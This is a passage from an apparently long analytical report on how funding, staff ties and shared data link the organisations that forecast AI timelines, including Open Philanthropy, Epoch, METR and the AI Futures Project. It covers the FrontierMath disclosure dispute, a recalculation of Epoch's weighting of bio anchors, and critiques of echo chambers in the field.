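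The remaining $73 million would have to come from other recipients, other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold, which the post also counts. Including Epoch would bring the total to $75 million, but the post doesn't mention Epoch as a recipient, and much of Epoch's work is collecting data and testing AI systems. Another commenter guessed that only about $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future goes into forecasting, and reached that figure only by counting METR and AI 2027. The $100 million figure may be right under a broad definition, but it doesn't measure spending on AI timelines.

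Coefficient Giving has since closed its Forecasting Fund. Forecasting had become a separate grantmaking area only in February 2024. When Open Philanthropy launched the area, it said its AI governance team had previously made the forecasting grants. A commenter on the forum post gives the fund's 2025 total as $15.9 million. If that is right, the $10.1 million for the Forecasting Research Institute was nearly two-thirds of it.

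Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. Applications closed in early February 2026. On February 25, the funder announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including the one for transformative AI.

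The Forecasting Fund's closure has a limited effect on AI timeline work. Open Philanthropy always listed its Epoch grants under risks from advanced AI, and it paid for the expert panel from the same area. Epoch received its largest gift seven months after the fund closed. But more forecasters must now apply to a budget that exists because the funder expects AI to transform the world. A forecaster who thinks that won't happen for a century could still do useful work with such a grant, but may find it harder to justify renewing it.

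### Who has worked where

Cotra has worked at both a funder and an organization that receives philanthropic funding. After bio anchors, she became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program in 2024, helped plan its AI giving in 2025 and now assesses risks at METR. While she was still at Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, which funds both METR and Epoch, listed her on its AI team page.

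Cotra's connection with Epoch goes beyond the grants. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed Cotra and Davidson in a group with Epoch's executive director and head of operations, separate from the research staff and advisers. By then, Davidson had moved from Open Philanthropy to Forethought. The same page listed Jean-Stanislas Denain as a senior researcher, and by November Denain had joined METR's technical staff. Recent work from METR, Epoch and Forethought therefore comes from three organizations with ties to people who worked on timelines at Open Philanthropy.

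Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, is a research adviser to Epoch AI. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, advises Epoch on strategy. Another Epoch adviser, Neil Thompson, is an academic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Swift Centre's head says some of its forecasters also worked on AI 2027.

When 80,000 Hours became independent of Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it, the new board of its main nonprofit included Alex Lawsen. 80,000 Hours described him as its former advising manager and a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy. He could oversee the publisher of Todd's review while working for the funder of several organizations the review drew on. Boards often include people with such experience, and nothing suggests that Lawsen took part in the review, but Open Philanthropy had a presence at both 80,000 Hours and Epoch.

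AI companies are part of the same job market. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker. These moves bring useful knowledge, since a former OpenAI researcher knows how a company runs its experiments and a former grantmaker knows which questions other groups have neglected. They also mean that a forecaster may one day want a job from someone whose claims they are now judging.

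Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, was an unpaid adviser to METR, which has tested models for Anthropic and other companies. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses the marriage and the financial interest it gives him in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He is no longer affiliated with METR. Readers can weigh these ties for themselves, but the disclosure doesn't show how much influence he had as an adviser.

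### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's most serious dispute over disclosure involved an AI company rather than its main donor. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI. It had asked mathematicians to write the problems and keep them confidential so that companies couldn't train their systems on the answers. Many observers assumed no AI company had seen the problems.

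OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for an earlier pilot. The first four versions of the paper describing FrontierMath didn't mention OpenAI. An acknowledgment appeared on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's strikingly high FrontierMath score.

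A contractor on the project complained in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors hadn't known about the company's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Some mathematicians had heard that an AI company was paying, but Epoch hadn't told them which one.

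In its later account, Epoch AI took more of the responsibility. It explained that the agreement had required OpenAI's permission for a public announcement but had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla admitted that it had disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. So the agreement explains the late public announcement, but not why so many contributors weren't told about the funding.

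Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the test problems. Commenters replied that the company could still run the test repeatedly while developing a model and keep whatever changes raised the score. Besiroglu also described the held-back problems as a safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch hadn't yet verified the o3 result. The mathematician personally believed the score was legitimate. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI hadn't answered when asked whether it used its access in training o3, and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the company's presentation of the model "manipulative and disgraceful".

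The amount OpenAI paid Epoch AI for FrontierMath is not public. One commenter estimated from job advertisements and the payments offered for each problem that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.2 million by then. The fairly small OpenAI contract did more visible damage to Epoch's reputation for independence than the much larger grants, because it restricted what Epoch could say and gave one company privileged access. Epoch says that OpenAI's access reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. Forecasters use results like these to judge how fast AI is improving, so a problem with the test can affect forecasts by people who have never taken money from OpenAI.

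### The departure to Mechanize

A few months later Besiroglu left Epoch to start Mechanize with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI automate all kinds of jobs. Epoch AI says Besiroglu and three other employees left to create it, but only the three founders appear in most accounts.

Some effective altruists saw it as a betrayal that former Epoch staff were now using their expertise to speed up AI, because Open Philanthropy had supported Epoch from a budget for reducing AI's dangers. Critics wanted forecasting groups to choose their employees more carefully, and one warned that funders would have less reason to support Epoch. Barnett answered that faster AI progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and that he didn't expect it to cause enough long-term harm to outweigh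 them.

Other people in the debate worried that the proposed remedy would bias forecasts. One of the founders had said that AGI was 30 to 40 years away, far later than most people in the movement expected. An organization that hired only people who feared AI and would never join an AI company might end up with mostly short-timeline staff, and its forecasts would then reflect its hiring. Some critics replied that a person can have long timelines and still oppose speeding AI up. That is true, but such people are probably harder to find. A rule about what employees do after they leave could therefore reduce the variety of opinion that makes a forecasting group worth consulting.

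Epoch didn't adopt such a rule. In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla called it natural for staff to outgrow the organization and noted that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Coefficient Giving also continued to fund Epoch, giving it $22.7 million well over a year after Mechanize was founded.

### What the organizations promise

In response to the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to name each benchmark's sponsors when it is released. It also said it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them.

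Epoch AI has also changed its rules for choosing partners. It now asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs", a question that wasn't in the otherwise similar list it published in June 2025. This is one of six considerations, not an absolute condition. Epoch AI prefers public results but allows exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it takes no position on whether AI progress is good. In *Making sense of AI*, it promises to publish research openly by default and to study facts "without an agenda".

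Editorial independence protects a finished report from a sponsor's veto, but it has less effect on what researchers choose to study or on the caution they exercise without a funder asking. In 2022, for example, someone at Epoch said that the group had at least three times dropped a project or cut information from an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

METR has stricter funding rules. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it fairly recently began refusing donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to gifts from these employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", because companies also give it free use of their models. METR still accepts this access, which it describes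 as significant. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

Epoch AI also has a financial interest unrelated to its donors. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work becomes more important. It discloses this on the same page as its grants. The investment makes sense as a hedge, but it means that Epoch forecasts AI progress while standing to gain financially when investors become more optimistic about that progress.

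## How far do the models and reviews rest on the same inputs?

Epoch AI's January 2023 review allows an unusually direct test of dependence, because Epoch published the weight it gave to each model and forecast. A reader can remove any model or forecast and recalculate the result. If several separate models support a figure, removing one should change it little.

### How Epoch weighted ten forecasts

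Eight Epoch AI staff members scored five models and, separately, five judgment-based forecasts. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. They also estimated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this question, meaning that things it calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Epoch AI then scaled each person's scores to add up to one and averaged them across the eight.

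| Forecast | Type | Weight within its type | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors (Cotra) | Model | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | Model | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Model | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insight-based model | Model | 0.03 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 0.03 | 25% |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 0.23 | 63% |
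| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgment | 0.17 | 60% |
| Karnofsky | Judgment | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgment | 0.08 | 40% |

Open Philanthropy's two models received 78% of the model weight, and Cotra's and Karnofsky's personal forecasts received 29% of the judgment weight.

Epoch combined the models and the judgments with different formulas and did not merge the two results. For the models, it took a plain weighted average of their probabilities, which amounts to treating the models as rival sets of assumptions and each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are right. For the judgments, it averaged the logarithms of the odds, reasoning that this works better for people who have already considered all the evidence they know of.

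For the models, the weighted average is

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 = 28.9%.

Epoch reports 27%. The gap probably arises because Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before combining them, and the curves don't pass exactly through the printed probabilities. Rounding of the weights doesn't explain the gap. The eight individual weights for bio anchors average 0.52 before rounding, and using the unrounded averages for all five models would raise the result to almost 30%.

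### What happens when a model drops out

Removing a model means scaling up the remaining weights in proportion so that they add up to one again. Without bio anchors, for example, the remaining weights add up to 0.50, so each one doubles.

| Models included | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| All five | 28.9% |
| Without bio anchors | 10.7% |
| Without semi-informative priors | 35.8% |
| Without phase transitions | 32.8% |
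| Without the insight-based model | 29.5% |
| Without whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Without both Open Philanthropy models | 10.3% |
| All five, with equal weights | 19.8% |

Cotra's bio anchors model supplies about four-fifths of Epoch's combined probability of 27%. Removing it lowers the figure by 18 percentage points, while removing any other single model changes it by no more than seven. For the end of the century, removing bio anchors lowers the weighted average from 51% to 24%. Someone who cites the 27% as the combined result of five models is therefore mostly citing Cotra's forecast, lowered by four models that forecast much later dates.

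The uneven weights are part of the reason. Even if the five models' errors were independent and equally large, an average with these weights would be only as precise as an equally weighted average of 2.8 models. Bio anchors is also far from the other models, so removing it lowers the result from 20% to 13% even with equal weights.

Epoch AI told readers to treat the combined figures with great caution because they are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the formula. But for 2050, at least, the weights matter more. Applying the formula that Epoch used for judgments to the models gives 24%, a smaller change than equal weighting makes.

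A weighted average gives some protection against double counting, because a duplicate entry distorts the result only if it adds extra weight. If Epoch had listed bio anchors twice and split the 0.50 weight between the two entries, the result would still be 29%.

The table also contains evidence that a shared employer does not produce shared conclusions. Cotra and Davidson worked for the same organization, on the same question, within a year of each other, and Davidson thanks both Cotra and Karnofsky for comments on his report. Yet their choice of method affected the results far more than their shared employer did. Their models put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 47% and 11%, and removing both gives almost the same answer as removing Cotra's alone.

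Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts aren't wholly separate, though. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts each calendar year as a trial, 8% if he counts researchers' working years, and 15% if he counts increases in the compute that developers use. He gave the compute version 30% of the initial weight in his overall central estimate. If training compute stopped growing, both his probabilities and Cotra's would fall, but his would fall much less.

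### Who wrote the other three models?

Ege Erdil, the Epoch researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, wrote the phase-transitions model. He entered it in Metaculus' 2022 *AI Progress Essay Contest*, which offered $6,500 in total prizes, and *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* lists it among the winners. The eight raters are anonymous, so it is unknown whether Erdil scored his own essay. Work by people who were at Open Philanthropy or worked at Epoch at some point received 94% of the model weight.

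Erdil's inputs have little in common with Cotra's. In Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI*, he starts from the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of world production over two million years. Hanson found that the economy grew at one fairly steady rate while people foraged, a much faster one once they farmed, and a still faster one after industry arrived. World production doubled about 8.9 times in the foraging phase, 7.5 times in the farming phase, and about ten times so far in the industrial phase. Erdil uses only those numbers to estimate when the next phase will begin. His preferred version gives a 14% chance that it begins within two more doublings, or about forty years at the current pace, and he thinks AI would be the cause in about 65% of cases.

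He had read about bio anchors and called its dates "extremely optimistic". He calculated that giving the next phase a 50% chance of beginning within two doublings would require evidence six times as probable if it were going to begin by then as if it were not. He didn't think AI progress up to 2022 came close. The essay is a useful second opinion by the standard that matters for independence, because he knew the leading model and was willing to reject its conclusion.

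The whole brain emulation model is older than Open Philanthropy's work on timelines. In a working paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute estimated when engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software. That requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a good enough scanner and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. Sandberg drew a random date for each requirement, took the latest, and repeated this 100,000 times. The median date was 2064. He named no funder in his acknowledgments and described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

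Sandberg also ran his model with a different historical dataset on computer performance. His median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of runs in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. Computing power was also the last requirement to be met in 56% of his successful runs. His model therefore relies heavily on computers getting cheaper, as Cotra's does, even though he got his data elsewhere and was forecasting a different technology.

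The insight-based model came from the Median Group, a research group, and it is unclear who paid for it. The group counted the AI discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as important as the LSTM, a type of neural network invented in the 1990s. The model combines a straight line fitted to this count with a guess about what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and it does not use compute directly.

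So the three smaller models bring in separate evidence, although some of the same people helped with more than one of them. Hanson encouraged Sandberg to build his model, supplied the data for Erdil's and reviewed the whole of Davidson's report. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggested the method Sandberg used to estimate the earliest possible date and commented on Davidson's draft. These contacts could have spread assumptions from one model to another, but they could also have helped catch errors, and the final probabilities clearly differ. Epoch's staff could have weighted the models more evenly, but they trusted the compute-based one most.

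### Judgments that already contain a model

Epoch's judgment-based average appears much less sensitive to which forecasts it includes. Its combined probability by 2050 is 57%, and removing any one of the five forecasts leaves it between 55% and 59%. Removing both Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts raises it to 59%.

Dropping Cotra's forecast from the list is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the other forecasters may still have drawn on her model, bio anchors. Epoch AI notes that the judgment-based forecasts may use models as inputs and calls them "posterior-forming", meaning that they express beliefs formed after taking evidence into account. If that evidence includes bio anchors, then the model contributes to both the model-based and judgment-based halves of the review.

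Cotra's forecast is the clearest case of overlap. In a 2022 update, she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. Epoch AI says she derived the new dates from the same model, after lowering the bar for what counts as transformative and becoming more confident that larger neural networks would be enough. The review therefore includes her model twice, with a weight of 0.50 among the models and, in adjusted form, 0.17 among the judgments.

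For someone who has already counted the original forecast, the adjusted version adds only the new information behind the change. Bio anchors gives 47% by 2050, or odds of about 0.89 to 1, and Cotra's later forecast gives 60%, or 1.5 to 1. The new information can therefore be worth at most a factor of about 1.7, the ratio between those odds. It is worth less than that because part of the increase came from using an easier milestone, which is not evidence of faster progress.

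Epoch's staff apparently saw the connection. They report that raters who gave more weight to bio anchors also tended to give more to Cotra's personal forecast. The correlation across the eight sets of weights is about 0.6. A rater who gave bio anchors too much weight would therefore tend to make the same mistake in both halves of the review.

Karnofsky's forecast has more varied ingredients. In his 2021 summary table, Karnofsky lists nine pieces of research, and six of them were reports from Open Philanthropy, a connection he disclosed:

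- bio anchors
- a study of how much computation the brain performs
- the semi-informative priors
- a report on whether economic growth could become explosive
- a projection of long-run economic history
- a review of past AI forecasts

The other three were a survey of AI researchers, a philosophical argument that this century is unlikely to be the most important one, and a reply to that argument.

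The six reports are not six separate lines of evidence, because some build on others. Bio anchors draws on the report on the brain, and the report on explosive growth reuses much of the analysis in the projection of economic history. Of the nine pieces, Karnofsky put only the survey and bio anchors under the heading of probability estimates. The rest dealt with the burden of proof, that is, whether a forecast of transformative AI this century is so strange that it needs extraordinary evidence. He took the semi-informative priors, which gave a 13% chance by 2060, as a reason not to be too surprised if transformative AI came soon.

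Karnofsky drew on both the survey of AI researchers and Cotra's bio anchors report, which could explain why his own forecast was so close to theirs. He gave about a 50% chance by 2060, as did the survey, and bio anchors gave 50% by 2055. He published no weights, so readers can't work out what his forecast would have been without bio anchors. Still, the surveyed researchers had reached a similar date without Cotra's report, and Karnofsky reasonably took this as some support for it.

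Epoch then simplified this forecast further by fitting a curve to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignoring the one for 2036. The curve gives 24% by 2030, while Karnofsky had said only that the chance was above 10% by 2036. Epoch warned that its curves would miss some of what he believed, and here the difference is large. A reader who compared only the 2030 numbers would think Karnofsky nearly agreed with Samotsvety, at 28%, but much of that agreement came from the curve.

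Samotsvety received the largest judgment weight, and all eight raters scored it highly. Its forecast had moved noticeably earlier between September 2022 and the version in the review. Epoch AI attributes a large part of the change to a shift from outside-view toward inside-view models. Bio anchors is by far the most prominent inside-view model in the review. Samotsvety's members were giving more weight to the same sort of argument, though they didn't necessarily adopt Cotra's dates, and their 2043 median is earlier than hers was in 2020. Epoch counted them as a separate forecast.

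The inputs to the Metaculus forecast are impossible to trace. It combined the predictions of 314 people, who could read anything they liked and didn't have to explain their reasoning. Some had surely read bio anchors, and others may have copied the existing median. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey were probably the least influenced by Open Philanthropy's reports, because most of them worked in a different field. They also gave the lowest probability by 2050, at 40%. Epoch's staff gave their forecast the least weight, 0.08, even though it probably shared the fewest inputs with the rest. The staff had a legitimate reason for caution, since only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied.

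If a reader averaged Epoch's two halves to get a single answer, bio anchors would have a weight of 25% as a model, and Cotra's updated version would add 8.5%. About a third of the answer would then come from one person's framework, not counting any influence it had on Karnofsky, Samotsvety and the Metaculus users.

It is reasonable to form a judgment from a model, and a forecaster who knows the model's weaknesses should correct for them. Davidson did this when he estimated how long an AI takeoff would last. His simulation had a median of 2.9 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years. He then adjusted the results by eye to allow for what the simulation left out. This barely changed the median, which became 3 years, but it widened the range, giving a 10% chance of more than 20 years. If a review listed the simulation and Davidson's personal estimate side by side, the nearly identical medians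 would not be independent evidence, because he based the estimate on the simulation.

### What later forecasters took from bio anchors

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) uses the most important input from bio anchors, the probability distribution for the compute needed to train AGI. Davidson's median is still 2043, while Cotra's is 2053, because he allowed for larger spending on the biggest training run, included the help that AI systems would give to AI research, and considered that developers might make up for a weaker system by running it on enormous amounts of compute.

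The two dates are therefore only a partial check on each other. Comparing them can show how much difference faster research or bigger budgets would make, but not whether Cotra's training requirement was right, because Davidson's default requirement of 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020 was in line with bio anchors. If the true figure were a thousand times lower, both dates would be too late.

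Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework but changed that number. When he wrote a widely read story in 2021 about what the next five years might look like, his median requirement was 3 × 10^29 operations, about 3.3 million times less than Davidson's later default. In the simple calculation from the start of this report, a difference of that size takes nearly 12 years to cover if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about six years if it grows 10.7-fold.

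In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, asked whether Open Philanthropy's long timelines had controlled its funding. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. He agreed that he saw his work as building on hers. Another commenter found this odd and thought his later models obviously didn't build on her work.

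Both can be right, depending on what "building on" means. Before Epoch averaged Cotra's model with others, Kokotajlo had argued against doing so. He saw the model as a framework that assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for instance, can enter a much higher compute requirement and get a later date. On this view, everybody should use the framework and argue about the inputs, and two people who use it with different inputs have not copied each other.

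Yudkowsky answered that if a method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, its result may only reflect what its user already believed. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the reverse. But he accepted that people often fit models to their intuitions, and that his own intuitions still played a central role.

If Yudkowsky is right, the models derived from bio anchors are several people's hunches in the same format. They would depend less on Cotra than they appear to, but they would also provide less evidence than long calculations seem to. If Kokotajlo is right, the calculation adds something, so a mistake in its structure could affect everyone who uses it. The most likely mistake is the assumption that progress depends mainly on compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it. Changing the parameters doesn't test that assumption and can hide the mistake.

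Cotra and Kokotajlo used the same framework but reached dates twenty years apart, so sharing a framework doesn't force people to share a date. Cotra and Davidson also reached different dates, even though they had the same employer.

### The measurements behind current forecasts

When Cotra wrote Bio anchors, she had little data on how quickly algorithms improve. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems from different years. They found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. In the passages of her report that a commenter quotes under Yudkowsky's post, Cotra assumes slower progress for transformative AI, with the compute required halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, or a 1.2- to 1.4-fold improvement a year.

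Epoch has since become the usual source for such rates. In 2024 its researchers estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Alexander's claim that the bio anchors forecast was about twenty years too late relies on data from Epoch, which once rated bio anchors the best model.

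In March 2025, forecasters also gained a direct measure of what AI systems can do, METR's time horizon. METR's researchers estimated how long skilled people need for each of about 170 tasks, most of them in software. They then had AI systems attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each system's success rate as the tasks got longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024 and early 2025.

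The AI 2027 forecasters used this trend within weeks. One of their two main models, which Lifland and colleagues call a time horizon extension, continues METR's trend until AI can do the work of the best engineers. The other started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also built. The December 2025 successor to these models again uses time horizons to estimate when AI will fully automate coding. METR supplies evidence to other forecasters and also publishes its own timeline.

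A simplified example shows how much such forecasts depend on a single trend. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one working day, about 8 hours, and that fully automating coding requires it to do tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours. That 250-fold increase is about eight doublings, which would take four years and eight months at seven months per doubling, or two years and eight months at four months per doubling. If the four-month rate, METR's more recent one, turned out to be a brief burst, every forecast that had extended it would be about two years too early, including the personal forecasts of people persuaded by the graph.

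These personal forecasts can enter a comparison twice, just as Cotra's did. For each milestone, Lifland and colleagues publish both their models' output and "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which a forecaster adjusts that output for whatever the model leaves out. One person can therefore supply several dates that all depend on METR's measurements. Lifland and colleagues label the dates clearly, but a journalist or another reviewer who lists them can easily drop the labels.

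The same work also influences people who don't build models. One AI researcher, who had once worked at a center that Open Philanthropy funded, commented on Yudkowsky's post that the two biggest influences on his timelines were work in the bio anchors tradition and METR's time horizons. He called compute-based forecasting the worst method "except all those other approaches that have been tried". If many researchers form their views this way, a survey of them will provide less independent evidence about AI than the number of replies suggests.

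Shared measurements are less worrying than shared opinions. Epoch's growth rates and METR's task results describe past events, and other researchers can examine the methods and try to reproduce the results. Using both also gives forecasters a check that Cotra lacked in 2020. If compute kept growing but time horizons stopped lengthening, forecasters would have a clear sign that compute was no longer enough, whereas a forecast based only on compute would not change.

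Even when a measurement is accurate, forecasters who interpret it the same way can all make the same mistake. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have a clear standard of success, while many jobs involve vague goals, other people and mistakes that nobody notices for months. If AI improves much more slowly at that kind of work, the time horizon could be correct for every task METR tested and all the forecasts could still be too early. Epoch's compute figures have a different weakness. Leading companies often don't disclose how much compute they use, so Epoch has to estimate it.

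Current forecasters still reach different dates from the same measurements. AI Futures Project reports that improvements to its model changed its views more than new evidence did over the same period. Assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research seem to matter at least as much as the data.

Some reviewers also use the views of company leaders. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* opens with them, including those of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose estimate for AGI went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to three to five years in January 2025. Company leaders see unreleased systems and internal results that neither METR nor Epoch can publish, so their forecasts contain some separate information. But these leaders also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Statistics on employment, productivity and company revenue would be a better check, because they come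 from outside the network and show whether AI is doing paid work, which compute trends and test tasks cannot establish.

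## Is the network an echo chamber, or do its members disagree?

People can share donors, colleagues and data and still argue with each other. Critics who call the network an echo chamber usually mean that its members keep hearing their own opinions and mistake the repetition for confirmation. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that this complaint mixes up two problems.

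In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear relevant outside voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would learn about every exciting development in opera and avant-garde art, but he might miss that his country was sliding into fascism, even though his friends had told him nothing false.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, because they discredit outsiders and build up each other's credentials. Members may hear what outsiders say but have learned to distrust them. To belong, a person must accept certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

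Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. A good argument from outside can break up a bubble, since people inside it have no particular reason to reject the argument. The same argument may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members already have an explanation for why outsiders would make it. A community can have both problems to different degrees.

Nguyen also describes how agreement can be weak evidence even when no one has copied anyone else. A man who believes in the Paleo diet picks his advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached that view independently, but he guaranteed their agreement by choosing them this way, so their agreement should barely raise his confidence.

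Something similar could happen in AI forecasting even if nobody chooses the members. Suppose 100 people study the question separately, and 30 conclude that transformative AI will probably arrive within twenty years. Those 30 have the strongest reason to change careers and work on it, while the other 70 go back to what they were doing. The 70 may have been wrong, but someone who later visits the field will meet only the 30 who independently reached the same conclusion, and won't know that most people who studied the question did not.

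Philosophers disagree about whether ignoring outsiders is always a mistake. Lackey regards the structure of an echo chamber as neutral in itself. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that all bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically bad for knowledge, so anyone in one should try to get out. In forecasting, a group loses little by ignoring people who have barely thought about the question. But it has to listen to them for a while to find out how much they have thought about it, and check again from time to time, because outsiders can learn.

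### What the critics describe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made an early version of the complaint in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, though about the study of existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse) rather than timelines in particular. They argued that the field relied on an unrepresentative moral outlook and neglected the methods of established risk research, and they called for more diversity among its members. Cremer later wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over the paper, including over whether it would cost them funding. If other potential critics fear losing funding, some will stay quiet, and the field will look more united than it is.

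Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who worked together at the technology-policy center Princeton CITP, studied the community's habits more closely in a 2024 article in First Monday. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four kinds of activity that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

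In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed says her team wanted to find out who did AI safety work. They started with grants from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Forecasting contributes to both. For example, a reader persuaded by 80,000 Hours' review of timelines could change careers and, a few years later, produce a forecast that goes into the next review. That forecast might be excellent, but the person who made it would have entered the field partly because of earlier forecasts.

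Ahmed adds in the interview that people post research on forums without peer review, and that a sense of urgency leads others to build on it quickly. The community also has its own foundations, think tanks and polling organizations, which supply figures to journalists and officials. Someone who sees that a think tank and a poll agree may not realize that both come from the same community. In a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed asked how speculation about AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers and the news media treat as inevitable.

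This account explains how a forecast could gain authority without gaining evidence. It is weaker as proof that the forecasts are wrong, since a true belief could spread the same way. A study that starts from one funder's grants will also tend to find people who are connected to each other and miss people who work on the same questions elsewhere. Ahmed herself says the community uses foundations, think tanks and polls as their designers intended. Other movements have long done the same, so in this respect the network may be unusual mainly in how fast it grew.

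Transformer's article on insularity is about people who work on AI safety, a group that is larger than the forecasters but overlaps with them. Coefficient Giving is the site's main funder, so the article is partly criticism from inside the network. Much of its evidence points to a bubble. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy.

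Many of these researchers publish on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The publication Transformer describes close friendships and romances among funders, researchers and company staff, many of whom live in the same few neighborhoods, and warns that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

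Belief in a short timeline can reduce outside review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Even the fastest conferences take about three months. The people who expect AGI soonest are therefore likely to be the least willing to wait for a review that might correct their forecasts.

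There is less evidence of an echo chamber, and the network and academics distrust each other. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote off work on alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. If academics refuse to engage with a community, it will have few outside voices even if its members are open to them.

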